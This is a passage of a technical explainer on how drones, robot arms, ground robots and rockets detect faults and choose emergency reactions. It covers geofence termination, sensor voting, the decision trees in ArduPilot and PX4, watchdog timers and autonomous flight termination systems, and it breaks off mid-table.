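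The weightless manoeuvre had not been flown when the design was described, but the size of such a region can be calculated from simple mechanics. Without air resistance, a drone in level flight at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall, where g is 9.81 m/s², and lands v√(2h/g) metres ahead of the point where its motors stopped, where v is its speed. From 30 metres up at 12 metres per second, that is about 30 metres, which is farther than the 24 metres the same drone needs to brake. A drone climbing at 20 metres per second rises another 20 metres after its motors stop, so the region must also leave room below the ceiling.

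*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of calculation with two real falls. Safeguard had a small explosive cutter that severed the motors' power cable. One drone was flying level at 4.9 metres per second, 28.5 metres up, when Safeguard cut its power. It landed about 15 metres farther on, 3 metres beyond the simple prediction. The other drone surged upwards when its operator switched it to automatic flight, then drifted towards the boundary with the wind as it tried to land. Safeguard cut its power before the safety pilot could regain control, and the drone travelled about 6 metres farther than predicted. Both drones stayed inside the fence.

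The researchers attributed the extra distance to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. They concluded that a 10-metre buffer would be enough in winds of up to 15 knots for drones flying no faster than 5 metres per second and no higher than 30 metres. Two falls are weak evidence for that figure, although simulations with varied wind and drag gave a similar result.

An owner who sets the outer fence to terminate therefore has to place it well inside the line that the wreckage must not cross. The drone flying at 12 metres per second travels 30 metres forward as it falls and needs a wind buffer of at least 10 metres, so the motors have to stop 40 metres before that line. The contingency fence has to be another 24 metres further in. On a square field 200 metres across, this leaves a square 72 metres across for normal flight, about 13 per cent of the area. At 5 metres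 per second, the drone could use more than half of the field.

### Attitude, motors and temperature

Limits can apply to how a robot moves as well as to where it is. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) says designers can define a safe region for the vehicle's whole state, including its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can safely fly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such combined limits on an F-16 fighter. The software kept the jet inside a geofence and above a minimum height while also limiting its load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the load factor that the software commanded stayed within the limit. The measured load factor slightly exceeded it, so a limit set exactly at the load factor that causes damage would have been too high.

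The same kind of check can supervise a learned controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a test setup in which a neural network flies an aircraft and a separate monitor gives control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds any of several limits. The monitor only needs to measure the aircraft's motion, so it can work even if nobody can explain the network's commands.

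On smaller drones, the tilt check described earlier detects tumbling. PX4 can also detect a rotary-wing drone that is sinking while level, and it terminates the flight if the drone stays too far below a reference height for a set time. PX4 lowers the reference height at the commanded descent rate plus 2 metres per second to avoid triggering termination during an intended descent.

PX4 checks each motor by comparing the current it draws with the current its command should require. A lost propeller makes the current too low, and a seized bearing makes it too high. Afman and colleagues used the same principle for the small actuators that set the angle of their drone's blades. An on-board model predicted each actuator's position, and the drone would abort if the measured position differed from the prediction by more than a set limit. That limit has to exceed the model's ordinary error, or a healthy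 actuator will trigger an abort.

Temperature matters partly because it affects other sensors' readings. ArduPilot can keep a drone on the ground until a heater on the autopilot board reaches its target temperature (45 degrees in the manual's example). When accelerometers give inconsistent readings, one of ArduPilot's recommendations is to let the autopilot warm up.

### Software and stored rules

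A robot also has to check the software and settings that all these tests use. At start-up, ArduPilot can compare a script's checksum with an expected value. A checksum is a short number computed from every byte of a file, so a damaged or substituted file will almost certainly produce a different one. The autopilot will not arm if its settings memory has failed, if its processor is running the main program too slowly, or if it finds a record of an earlier processor crash. According to ArduPilot, an aircraft with such a record is probably unsafe to fly.

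Undamaged settings can still contradict one another. ArduPilot rejects a fence whose sides overlap and a maximum altitude below the minimum. It also rejects a critical battery level equal to or higher than the low level, since the drone would then carry out its emergency reaction before its milder one or at the same time. It can require the stored mission to include a landing. PX4 rejects a mission if any part of the route comes too close to the fence. But if the owner changes the fence margin after uploading a mission, PX4 doesn't recheck the mission until the drone enters mission mode or the owner uploads a new mission or fence.

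These tests cannot detect a fence that is consistent and undamaged but in the wrong place. Vagal and colleagues point out that a fence that is too small around a prison lets drones in, while one that is too large keeps them out of neighbouring streets. Young and colleagues therefore adopted standards that airlines' suppliers use for navigation data. The standards require a record of every change to the data, back to its origin, and evidence that the data is current and complete. The drone has nothing on board to compare the data with, so the people who prepare the data do part of the checking.

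### Voting between sensors

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and a third can help settle it. In two-of-three voting, the robot reacts only if at least two of three sensors report a danger. Suppose each sensor has a probability p of raising a false alarm during a flight, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, and each has a probability of p²(1 − p) of raising a false alarm while the remaining sensor does not. All three do so with probability p³. Adding these gives

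3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, so voting reduces false trips from one flight in a hundred to about one in 3,400. The same formula gives the chance that the vote misses a real danger, if each sensor misses it independently with probability p. Other rules reduce one error by increasing the other:

| Rule for reacting | False trip, p = 0.01 | Failure to trip, p = 0.01 |
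|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

In tests by Geuther and colleagues, Safeguard sent the command to cut the motors if either of its two satellite position sources failed or if their readings differed too much. This rule makes sense for equipment whose only task is to keep a drone inside a fence, but it roughly doubles the chance that a faulty receiver will destroy a healthy drone. A third source would reduce that risk but add weight, cost and power consumption.

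### When every sensor is wrong together

The figure of 0.0003 holds only if the sensors fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or misleads several sensors at once. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that affects all three. The probability that the vote gives a false alarm is then 0.001 from the shared cause alone and about 0.0012 in total, four times the calculated figure. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind could not bring the total below 0.001.

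Satellite receivers are especially prone to shared failures. Young and colleagues note that all satellite positioning systems have many ways of failing in common, such as signals that bounce off buildings or become too weak. Three receivers on a drone in a narrow street may all give the same wrong position. The mounting can also be a shared cause. Geuther and colleagues first placed Safeguard's satellite antennas on a tray under the drone's upper deck. When they moved the antennas to the top, which had a clear view of the sky, the errors in position and height fell sharply.

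The remedy is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Safeguard can get a second position from a network of small transmitters on the ground, which a satellite fault doesn't affect, though a tall building could still block both signals. To detect magnetic interference, ArduPilot compares the compasses with each other and also compares the measured field strength with what a compass should normally read. If a steel roof distorts two compasses equally, they will still agree with each other, but the field strength check might detect the distortion.

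Safeguard applies the same idea to software. It uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside the fence. One counts crossed lines, and the other adds up the angles through which the boundary turns around the drone, which total a full circle if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. A programming error in one method is unlikely to appear in the other, but both use the same stored boundary and the same position, so an error in the boundary or the position would affect both.

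Some failures go undetected because nothing on board measures them. ArduPilot warns that its standard protection for fixed-wing aircraft does not detect motor failures, brief losses of power to the autopilot or faulty flight software. More sensors or separate hardware can detect many of these. But a propeller with a hairline crack may produce normal thrust at a normal current until it breaks. Even when a drone passes every test, the results do not show whether its landing place is clear of people.

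## How does a decision tree choose the reaction?

Several of a robot's checks can fail at once, but the robot can carry out only one reaction at a time. For example, a drone can't both fly home and land where it is. ArduPilot's functions for the Outback Challenge have a separate branch for each fault, while PX4 ranks its reactions by severity and carries out the most severe one triggered. Given the same faults, one method can crash an aircraft that the other tries to bring down gently.

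### A branch for each fault

The main branches of ArduPilot's tree are:

| What has happened | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| It has crossed the geofence, climbed above its pressure-altitude limit or gone too far from where it armed | Terminates |
| It has lost both satellite position and the ground station | Terminates, if the owner has turned this branch on |
| It has lost satellite position only | Jumps to a part of the mission prepared for this fault |
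| It has lost the ground station only | Jumps to another prepared part of the mission |
| None of these | Continues |

The top branch ignores why the aircraft crossed the fence. A gust that carries a healthy aircraft over it triggers termination just as a jammed rudder would, even if the operator is in full contact and about to turn back. To terminate the flight, the autopilot turns off the throttle and moves every control surface to its limit, which puts the aircraft into a spin. Nobody can reverse this once it has begun. An aeroplane that also has lifting rotors can instead land vertically at once.

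A stored mission is a numbered list of steps, and for each fault the owner enters the number of the step the aircraft should jump to. The steps from there on can include anything a mission can, such as a change of height or an automatic landing. Putting these details in the mission keeps the tree small. Under the settings for the 2014 competition, an aircraft that lost its ground station went to a holding point, circled for two minutes and returned to the airfield. One that lost satellite positioning circled where it was for 30 seconds before returning.

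Some branches need the owner to set a step number. If it is still zero, the aircraft registers the fault but keeps to its route. After losing contact with the ground station, the aircraft normally jumps to the set step only if it is flying a stored mission. In cruise mode, where a pilot steers and the autopilot holds the height, it carries on unless the owner has changed an option.

The autopilot terminates the flight only if the setting is 42, or 43 for the vertical landing. With any other value, it sends a message that termination is due but leaves the controls alone. This guards against accidental crashes and makes test flights possible, but the tests don't reproduce the real reaction. ArduPilot's ordinary protections stay active unless the value is 42, so an aircraft that crosses the fence during a test may fly back to a return point instead of crashing, as it would on competition day.

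### A ranking of reactions

PX4's list of reactions runs from a warning through hold, return, land and disarm to terminate. The owner assigns a reaction to each fault, although not every fault allows every reaction. Suppose the owner has chosen return for loss of the pilot's sticks and land for loss of the ground station. A drone that loses both will land. If r₁ to rₖ are the ranks of the reactions that the current faults have triggered, the rule is

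reaction = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ).

Under this rule, the order in which faults occur doesn't matter, and an extra fault never makes the reaction milder. An engineer who adds a check has to choose a reaction for it, but doesn't have to write a new branch for every other fault that might occur at the same time.

If the drone can't carry out the reaction that the ranking selects, PX4 works down the chain described earlier, from hold through return and land to a mode called Descend. Descend requires only the drone's attitude, meaning how far it is tilting and in which direction. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)*, a multirotor drone keeps its attitude and sinks at its usual landing speed, drifting with the wind. An aeroplane can't sink on the spot, so according to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, it circles at a fixed bank angle for a set time, in case its position estimate recovers,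 then descends at half a metre per second while the circle drifts.

The last reaction in such a chain has to work when almost everything else has failed, but Descend used to require a valid altitude estimate as well as attitude. In *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a user reported that a drone had stopped its motors in flight after losing manual control. One reply suggested that the autopilot had terminated the flight because no other automatic mode was available. The user asked why the drone needed a barometer to descend, and a developer recalled that he had recently removed the altitude requirement, starting with version 1.16. The user couldn't reproduce the fault, so this explanation remains a guess, but a chain whose last step requires a sensor that may have failed can end with the motors stopping in flight.

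Ground vehicles can have a shorter chain of fallbacks because they can stop. In ArduPilot's rover software, the owner can set the vehicle to respond to lost radio contact with SmartRTL, a mode that retraces its path home. If the rover can't enter that mode, it either returns by the ordinary method or holds its position, depending on the setting. In an empty field, holding position may be a safe state.

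### The same two faults on two aircraft

Suppose two identical aeroplanes, one with each autopilot, are flying stored missions at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, in a wind of 5 metres per second. Neither has an airspeed sensor, and neither is set to react if it loses the signal from the pilot's sticks. Both treat the ground station as lost after ten seconds without a heartbeat.

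The ArduPilot owner has turned on the branch for losing both the ground station and satellite position. The PX4 owner has set the aircraft to return if it loses the ground station, after a five-second reaction delay. PX4 also needs a limit on dead reckoning, here five seconds, and a wait before Descend starts to lower the aircraft, here 30 seconds. These PX4 settings are illustrative.

| Time | Aircraft with ArduPilot | Aircraft with PX4 |
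|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Receives its last heartbeat | Receives its last heartbeat |
| 12:00:10 | Jumps to the lost-link part of its mission | Starts to circle |
| 12:00:15 | Continues on the lost-link route | Turns for home |
| 12:01:00 | Loses satellite position | Loses satellite position |
| 12:01:03 | Terminates | Continues by dead reckoning |
| 12:01:05 | Is falling | Has no valid position, so it circles in Descend |
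| 12:01:35 | Is on the ground | Starts to descend |
| 12:04:55 | Is on the ground | Reaches the ground |

The PX4 aircraft drifts for 230 seconds, so it comes down about 1,150 metres downwind of where it lost its position estimate. An object falling freely from the ArduPilot aircraft's height and speed would land about 90 metres ahead. A spinning aeroplane wouldn't follow that path exactly, but it would still land far closer than the drifting one.

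The ArduPilot aircraft crashes because its tree has a branch for losing both satellite position and the ground station. Without a position, it may stray out of its permitted airspace, and without a ground station, nobody can correct it. Under the competition's rules, that danger is worse than losing the aircraft. PX4's ranking has no entry for the two faults together. The lost link triggers Return, but Return and Land are both impossible without a position, so the aircraft switches to Descend.

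Each choice has a drawback. If the satellite signal comes back at 12:01:10, the PX4 aircraft leaves Descend and can fly home, but the ArduPilot aircraft has already been destroyed because it lost satellite reception for little more than three seconds. If the signal does not return, the PX4 aircraft crosses more than a kilometre of ground that nobody has checked and is still moving at flying speed when it lands.

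The PX4 column would be different for an aircraft with an airspeed sensor. PX4 would continue to treat the position estimate as valid, so the aircraft would keep flying home by dead reckoning. If the estimate became too inaccurate during the return, PX4 would only send a warning, which the ground station might never receive because it has lost contact. The aircraft could then try to land hundreds of metres from home.

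The owners could also reverse the outcome by changing the settings. ArduPilot terminates for a double loss only if a setting enables it. A newer version of PX4 can terminate where it would otherwise descend, an option its developers intend for aircraft with parachutes. Termination is off by default in both, so someone has to decide in advance that a crash is acceptable.

### Counting the combinations

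A designer might prefer to list every possible combination of faults and choose a reaction for each. The list soon becomes unmanageable. One yes-or-no check has two results, and each additional check doubles the number of combinations, so n checks have

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ combinations.

Ten yes-or-no checks have 1,024 possible combinations of results. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each combination would need about 85 hours. Twenty checks have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about ten years of nonstop work.

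Real autopilots have more than ten checks, and the right reaction also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Nine of the conditions in PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, a web page for trying out faults, can combine in 512 ways. They include an invalid attitude, an invalid global position and a missing mission. The user can also select any of 15 flight modes and five vehicle types, which brings the total to 38,400 combinations. Many of these can't occur, since a drone that has lost its attitude estimate will usually have lost its position as well, but someone has to work out which ones to exclude.

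Severity ordering avoids having to list a reaction for every combination of check results. With ten checks, the owner makes ten choices, and the rule supplies a reaction for all 1,024 combinations. ArduPilot also avoids the full list, by naming only the few combinations its developers considered important. The developers must therefore identify the important combinations themselves, and a mistake in a rare combination can go unnoticed for a long time.

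A student team found such a mistake by accident. *PX4 Mission Mode Crash*, written by a team member, describes a flight with a custom-built agricultural drone running PX4 version 1.8.2. The pilot took off without a data link to a ground station and switched to a stored mission. The autopilot immediately terminated the flight and recorded that it had lost both the data link and satellite position, although the log showed more than ten satellites and a position error of less than 5 metres. The pilot tried to take over as the drone fell, but termination had already stopped the motors permanently.

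The student read the source code and found a branch that terminated an automatic flight if the data link was missing. He could not find the test for lost satellite position that should have gone with it. A PX4 developer looked at the code, agreed with the student and called it "absolutely terrifying". The developer believed nobody had noticed earlier because nobody had flown without a data link while termination was turned on. The students had turned it on because their competition required the drone to terminate its flight after losing radio control.

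Only three conditions had to coincide: an automatic mode, no data link and termination turned on. Ten conditions form only 120 sets of three, so a team can test every set even when it can't test all 1,024 combinations. These tests would still miss rarer mistakes that occur only when four or five conditions coincide.

PX4's developers later made such tests easier. *PX4 Dev Call* (2022) includes a proposal to change how the autopilot handles failsafes, using a new design that developers could also run as a web application. The resulting simulator runs the same code in a browser as the vehicle runs in flight. A student could enter the team's settings there and see the selected reaction without risking a drone.

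### What a severity ranking leaves out

The ranking selects the most severe reaction that any single fault triggers, so it cannot escalate when faults combine. If a lost link triggers a return and a poor position estimate triggers a hold, the ranking selects the return, never a termination, even if the two faults together are far more dangerous than either alone. A designer who considers the pair that dangerous has to add an explicit branch for it, as ArduPilot's developers did.

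The ranking can also select a severe reaction that has become useless. Suppose the owner of a PX4 drone has set it to terminate flight and open a parachute when the battery is almost empty, and to land when the parachute has a fault. The parachute fails at 100 metres and the drone begins to land, but the battery reaches its emergency level on the way down. Termination outranks landing, so under PX4's rule the drone turns off its controllers and relies on the broken parachute. A branch that checked the parachute before terminating would prevent this, but it would add one more interaction to review.

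Two identical reactions can also conflict. A PX4 aeroplane can have a contingency fence inside its outer fence. If the owner has chosen hold for both, an aeroplane that crosses the inner fence circles around the point where it crossed. That circle may take it over the outer fence, where a second hold would move the circle farther out, so PX4 makes an exception and keeps the original circle.

PX4 makes another exception for aeroplanes with lifting rotors. If such an aircraft can no longer fly on its wings, it normally switches to its rotors. The owner can disable this switch above a chosen height, because a long descent on rotors may drain the battery and cause a crash.

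A ranking also depends on each reaction working as intended. An older edition of PX4's user guide warned that the landing mode for aeroplanes was broken and that switching to it caused a fly-away. At that time, a pair of faults that raised the reaction from return to land would have made an aeroplane less safe, even though the ranking had worked as designed.

### Trees with a memory

A plain decision tree has no memory, so the same check results always lead to the same reaction. A drone needs memory to keep returning after a fault clears, or to hover for five seconds before it turns for home. Engineers often use a state machine for this. It stores the robot's current state and the rules for moving to another, so the same reading can lead to different actions in the "mission" and "return" states.

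Another alternative is a behaviour tree, which is common in robotics and video games. The program runs through the tree many times a second. Some nodes try a list of actions in order until one works, much as PX4 tries to return, then to land, then to descend. Large behaviour trees are easier to change than large state machines because engineers can move or reuse a branch without rewriting the transitions between all the states. With any of these structures, engineers still have to decide what should happen when faults combine.

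### Choosing a reflex for a robot arm

A robot arm that bumps into a person also has to choose among several reactions within a fraction of a second, without waiting for a command. The standard reaction is to stop. That works well if the arm has hit a raised hand, because the person can pull the hand away. But if the hand is between the arm and a table, stopping can trap it there.

In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues propose a tree that accounts for such differences. It classifies a collision by the arm's task, what the arm is holding, what it has hit, the state of the person and any dangerous objects nearby. These criteria include whether an object is sharp, whether a container has to stay upright and whether the person expected contact. The initial blow is over too quickly for the arm to soften it, so the choice of reflex affects only what follows, and the arm has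 to move at a safe speed beforehand to limit the blow itself.

A tree with so many details can grow too large, just as a list of faults can, and Vorndamme and colleagues reduce this problem by specifying the task first. In their example, an arm picks up an open container of screws and moves it across a table while an experienced worker stands nearby. Most of the details are then known in advance. The two that remain are whether the arm is holding the container and whether the worker's hand is free to move, which gives four situations.

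The team tested ten reflexes on a Franka arm, using a force sensor that imitates a human hand. In one experiment, the arm came down on the sensor at 0.228 metres per second. In another, it struck a rigid obstacle with a long tool, which twisted the robot's hand. In the last, it hit an obstacle above it, and the sensor underneath detected whether the recoil caused a second collision.

| Reflex | How it works | Result |
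|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the position at the moment of contact | Among the two best, but can trap a hand |
| Zero gravity | Supports only the arm's own weight, so a person can push it away | Among the two best |
| Super zero gravity | The same, but easier to push | Suitable with an empty hand, but tilted a carried object too far |
| Hybrid | Moves freely but keeps its orientation | Suitable, and kept a carried object upright |
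| Straight retraction | Backs away along the direction of the force | Hit the sensor again, with forces below the limit |
| Super stop | Yields easily, then stops after 2 cm | Suitable |
| Joint retraction | Backs away by turning its joints | Slightly too fast |
| Stop and retract | Stops for a tenth of a second, then backs away | Slightly too fast |
| Admittance | Moves at a speed that rises with the push | Far too fast, and exceeded the arm's own limits |
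| Admittance stop | The same, but stops after 2 cm | Pressed hard on the sensor in a second collision |

Four of the ten reactions exceeded the limits, and all four were attempts to move out of the way or yield to the push. A reaction that seems gentler can therefore be worse than a plain stop. The results also support choosing the reaction to fit the situation, with zero gravity for a trapped hand, a stop for a free hand, and a reflex that keeps the container level when it is full.

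These findings hold for one kind of arm and one task. The team took its force limits from a safety standard but set several other limits from experience, because no medical data exists to justify exact values. Its method also assumes one robot, one person, and one unexpected contact at a time. The most demanding assumption is that the arm can identify which situation it is in. The experiments measured how well each reflex performed, not whether the arm could distinguish a trapped hand from a free one. Vorndamme and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary perception is beyond current technology, and they leave the development of that component to future work.

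Their design includes a reaction for when the tree has no answer. A state machine moves the arm between normal work, reflex, waiting for a signal and recovery. If no reflex has passed the tests for a situation, the arm enters a state called "No safe reflex" and stops before the collision. Unlike an aeroplane outside its tested situations, the arm can stop and wait. It continues only after the obstacle has moved, or after a new plan or an additional reflex has made the situation manageable.

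Vorndamme and colleagues rule out machine learning for choosing reflexes under today's safety standards because a learned program offers no guarantee. They expect it could later choose among reflexes that have already passed the tests for the situation. Even a poor choice would then be a reflex that reviewers had approved, provided the arm had identified the situation correctly.

### Predictable reactions and unforeseen events

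A fixed tree lets people know before the mission what the robot will do. An airfield can keep the route of a lost-link return clear, and a safety officer can ask for a different reaction beforehand. ArduPilot users can switch off satellite reception or the ground station's heartbeat in a simulator and watch how the aircraft responds. A fixed tree also makes accidents easier to explain. The student whose drone crashed traced the fall to a block of code and reported it the same day. But anyone could have read that block before the crash, and apparently nobody had recognised the danger.

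Simulation helps with combinations of faults that the robot can detect, but not with conditions that none of its checks measure. A drone in Descend will come down on a motorway if the wind takes it there, because none of its checks covers roads. Designers can add a camera and a branch for traffic, but only if they anticipate traffic, and the extra check doubles the number of combinations.

A robot that worked out its own reaction during the emergency could respond to things its designers never listed, for example by landing in an empty field it had detected. But the people responsible for it would have to accept a reaction they could not have predicted, from a system that may be working with damaged sensors. How much that matters depends on the reaction. A poor choice between two empty fields may break a propeller, while a mistaken termination destroys the aircraft and could kill somebody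 underneath it.

This favours a mixed design, in which the conditions for termination stay few, fixed and open to review, while the robot has more freedom to choose among reactions it can still reverse. Vorndamme and colleagues similarly fix the set of permitted reflexes but leave open how the arm selects one. Designers still have to decide what the robot does when nothing on its list applies. For an aircraft, they should choose a default that relies on as few working parts as possible, and consider the ground where the aircraft is likely to come down.

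## What if the main computer is what has failed?

If the processor running the decision tree freezes, the tree can't choose a reaction and the self-checks stop too, while the motors may keep turning at the last commanded speed. A kill switch that shares a sensor or power supply with the controller can also fail along with it, in what is called a common-cause failure, since one loose connector can shut down both.

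Suppose a drone's controller fails in one flight in 1,000, and its kill switch fails to act one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 flights. Now suppose that one in ten controller failures also disables the kill switch, perhaps because the fault lies in a shared power supply. The chance of a drone with neither control nor a kill switch is then

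0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about one flight in 9,200. Even a kill switch that never failed on its own would improve this only to one in 10,000. The designer gains far more by removing the shared part.

### Watchdog timers

When the main program hangs and stops resetting its watchdog timer, the timer usually restarts the processor. A restart can clear a temporary fault such as a memory error, and the robot then regains all its abilities.

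If a drone loses all thrust for two seconds while the timer runs out and the processor restarts, it falls about 20 metres. A shorter timer reduces the fall, but it may also restart a program that was merely busy, which is dangerous in flight. If the cause of the failure is permanent, such as a corrupted setting, the processor may restart repeatedly until the drone hits the ground.

Many processors have a watchdog on the same chip, but a separate circuit is more independent because it need not share the processor's power supply. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a NASA prototype for rockets in which the program had to produce a square wave, a signal that alternates between high and low, and a circuit independent of the processor monitored it. The alternation matters because a frozen program leaves the signal at whichever level it last set, and a circuit that only checked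 for a high level might miss the failure.

A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but it can't detect one that runs on schedule and produces wrong answers. For example, an autopilot that confuses feet with metres will keep resetting its watchdog timer on schedule, even if the error makes the aircraft crash.

### A second processor

Many circuit boards that run ArduPilot have a second, smaller microcontroller, which sends the signals to the motors and control surfaces. With the functions written for the Outback Challenge, this microcontroller terminates the flight if the main processor stops communicating with it.

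An owner can also add a separate termination board. The autopilot sends it a pulse ten times a second on one wire and can send a termination command on another. When the owner uses both wires, the pulse continues after a termination command, which distinguishes a deliberate termination from an autopilot crash.

The second processor can act when the main one can't, but it has no independent information about the aircraft's position or tilt. It therefore can't fly the aircraft home and can only move the outputs to preset positions. It may also share the main processor's power supply.

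The watchdog and the second processor can work against each other. If the watchdog would restore the autopilot after one second, but the second processor terminates the flight after half a second without a signal, the aircraft crashes even though a restart would have saved it. The designer has to give the second processor the longer limit, and accept that an aircraft whose autopilot has failed permanently will fly uncontrolled until that limit runs out.

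### A safety board on a ground robot

A ground robot can usually respond to a failed computer by stopping. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a safety board in the wheeled Panther robot that constantly exchanges messages with the robot's built-in computer. If the messages cease, the board immediately stops the motors and latches the emergency stop.

The board also responds to a fault signal from the motor controllers, which can detect problems such as a sudden spike in torque. External equipment can stop the robot by opening a normally closed wire loop, so a broken wire also stops the robot. If the loop had to close to stop the robot, a broken wire would disable the stop button without anyone noticing.

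Software can also request an emergency stop. The process that communicates with the board then stops sending it messages, and the board reacts as it would to a crash. Each request also tests part of the protection against a real crash.

The owner can use a small switch on the board to turn off latching after a computer crash. This may be convenient during development, when crashes are common, but it also disables the software stop, including the one on the robot's web page and gamepad.

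By default, the board needs only a command from the built-in computer to release the latch, so the computer whose crash stopped the robot can also allow it to move again. The computer sends that command only on request, so a restart alone doesn't release the robot, but a faulty program could make the request. In a stricter setting, somebody first has to press and release the emergency button on the robot. In the loosest setting, which Husarion describes as the least safe, the latch releases automatically when the cause disappears, so a computer that kept crashing and restarting could make the robot stop and start repeatedly.

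### A separate unit with its own sensors

All these devices can miss an autopilot that is running normally but using wrong information. NASA's Safeguard, the separate geofence unit described earlier, can catch this fault because it finds the drone's position with its own receivers and compares it with its own copy of the boundary. The autopilot can't prevent Safeguard from cutting power to the motors.

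| Device | What trips it | What it may still share with the controller | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog on the processor's chip | The program stops resetting it | Chip and power supply | Restart the processor |
| ArduPilot's second microcontroller | The main processor falls silent | Circuit board and power supply | Move the outputs to preset positions |
| Husarion's safety board | Silence, a motor fault, a button or an open circuit | The computer that releases the latch | Brake the wheels |
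| Safeguard | Its own position data shows danger, fails or disagrees | Satellite signals | Warn the autopilot, then cut motor power |

The more independent these devices are, the less they can usually do to save the robot. A watchdog can restore normal flight, while Safeguard can only warn the autopilot or make the drone fall. To land the drone, Safeguard would need its own flight software and control of the motors, which would make it a second autopilot that could fail in many of the same ways. A designer can instead combine several devices, so that the system tries a restart first and cuts power only if nothing else has worked.

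### How a rocket decides to destroy itself

The autonomous flight termination system on a rocket takes this independence further than is practical on most drones. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's path and sent a radio command to destroy the rocket if it became dangerous. An autonomous system makes that decision on board. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, the system uses several navigation sensors and rules that engineers load before launch. NASA's unit weighs less than 3 pounds and normally draws less than 7 watts. People still decide whether the weather and the area below are suitable for a launch.

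The SpaceX Falcon 9 uses such a system. Its developers wanted several boosters to be able to return at once, which officers would find difficult to supervise. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, describes the system as functionally independent of the rocket. It has two or more units, each with redundant sensor inputs, and any one unit can terminate the flight. SpaceX first ran it on thirteen flights in shadow mode, in which it made decisions but could not carry them out. It became the primary system on 19 February 2017.

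The units run shared core software from NASA, the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA, inside a layer of code that SpaceX wrote for its rocket. A separate file contains the rules for the mission, so the operator can change the permitted flight path without rewriting the core program. Simpson lists the types of rule in NASA's earlier prototype:

| Rule | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a measured value exceeds a limit |
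| Boundary | Whether the rocket or its predicted impact point has left a corridor or entered a forbidden zone |
| Gate | Whether the rocket or its impact point has crossed a line between two points |
| Moving gate | Whether the rocket or its impact point is ahead of or behind a line that moves during the flight |
| Green time | How long the rocket can safely fly without valid tracking data |

Rules can depend on one another, and breaking one does not always end the flight. For example, a threshold rule can detect that the first stage has burned out, and a different rule can then apply to the second stage.

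The impact point is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h that is climbing at speed u would fall back to the ground after

T = (u + √(u² + 2gh))/g seconds.

If a rocket's engines stop at a height of 30 kilometres while it is climbing at 800 metres per second, the time to impact, T, is about 195 seconds. If the engines had also been adding 20 metres per second of sideways speed every second, each second of thrust would have moved the impact point by about 20 × 195 metres, or 3.9 kilometres. A rocket can therefore be directly above its planned path while its impact point moves quickly towards a town.

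The same figures show how the green-time rule works. If the impact point was 60 kilometres from a protected area when tracking data was lost, and can move towards it at no more than 3.9 kilometres per second, the rocket can fly for about 15 seconds without the data. This limit changes during the flight, unlike the fixed timeout on a typical drone's radio link.

NASA claims that removing the human officer saves 3 to 5 seconds. *Flight Abort Rule Development*, guidance from the FAA, the US regulator that licenses commercial launches, counts the officer's decision time as a separate delay, alongside hardware, software and communication delays. An on-board unit removes the officer's decision and the radio command, but its hardware and software still take time. In the example above, the impact point moves 12 to 19 kilometres in 3 to 5 seconds. The operator can therefore place the termination line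 that much closer to the protected area, which leaves more room for a rocket that is off course but could still recover.

### Voting to fire, and disarming afterwards

In the prototype, each processor chose one navigation solution and checked it against the rules. A hardware circuit then counted the processors' votes to arm and fire the explosives. It treated a tie as a decision to fire, so with two processors a single vote was enough. This is the "either of two" rule from the earlier comparison of sensor votes, which has a higher rate of false trips. The developers also kept communication between processors to a minimum, so that a fault in one was less likely to spread.

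NASA tested the prototype on a SpaceX Falcon 1 in March 2007. Both processors correctly issued the arm and fire commands when the predicted impact point entered a test zone, and withdrew them when it left. But bad data from a satellite receiver made one processor register the first stage's burnout and the second stage's ignition too early. If a termination rule had depended on either event, that processor alone could have destroyed a healthy rocket under the tie rule. In a sounding-rocket test the year before, one model of receiver lost its signal at ignition and did not regain it during the flight. Extra processors would not have helped if every receiver had failed that way.

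The procedures also included safing (disarming the system) after the powered part of the flight. By then, the rocket no longer threatens the areas around its launch path, and an accidental explosion could only do harm. Safing must not happen early, because if a false burnout signal disarmed the explosives, they could not destroy the rocket while its engines were still running.

Even when the decision to destroy a rocket is correct, the command must reach the explosives and the explosives must work. SpaceX has said that termination started during Starship's test flight in April 2023, but O'Callaghan (2023) reported in *Termination shock* that something then went wrong.

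### When people are on board

An uncrewed rocket can be designed to favour destruction when its termination system has a fault, but on a crewed rocket that design may kill the crew. In a technical bulletin, NASA (2023) calls the equipment "fail-destruct" and warns that an accidental firing could bypass the crew's escape system. It therefore requires the system to tolerate two faults without firing if firing would kill the crew.

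Adding another unit can't prevent accidental firing, because the new unit could also fire by mistake. The protection has to be inside each unit, such as inhibits, which are switches that must all close before current can reach the explosive. Three independent inhibits in series tolerate two faults, because the third still blocks the current.

Suppose each inhibit has a 1 per cent chance of closing when it shouldn't and a 1 per cent chance of staying open when it should close. If all these failures are independent and either unit can fire, the results are:

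| Arrangement | Fires by mistake | Fails to fire |
|---|---|---|
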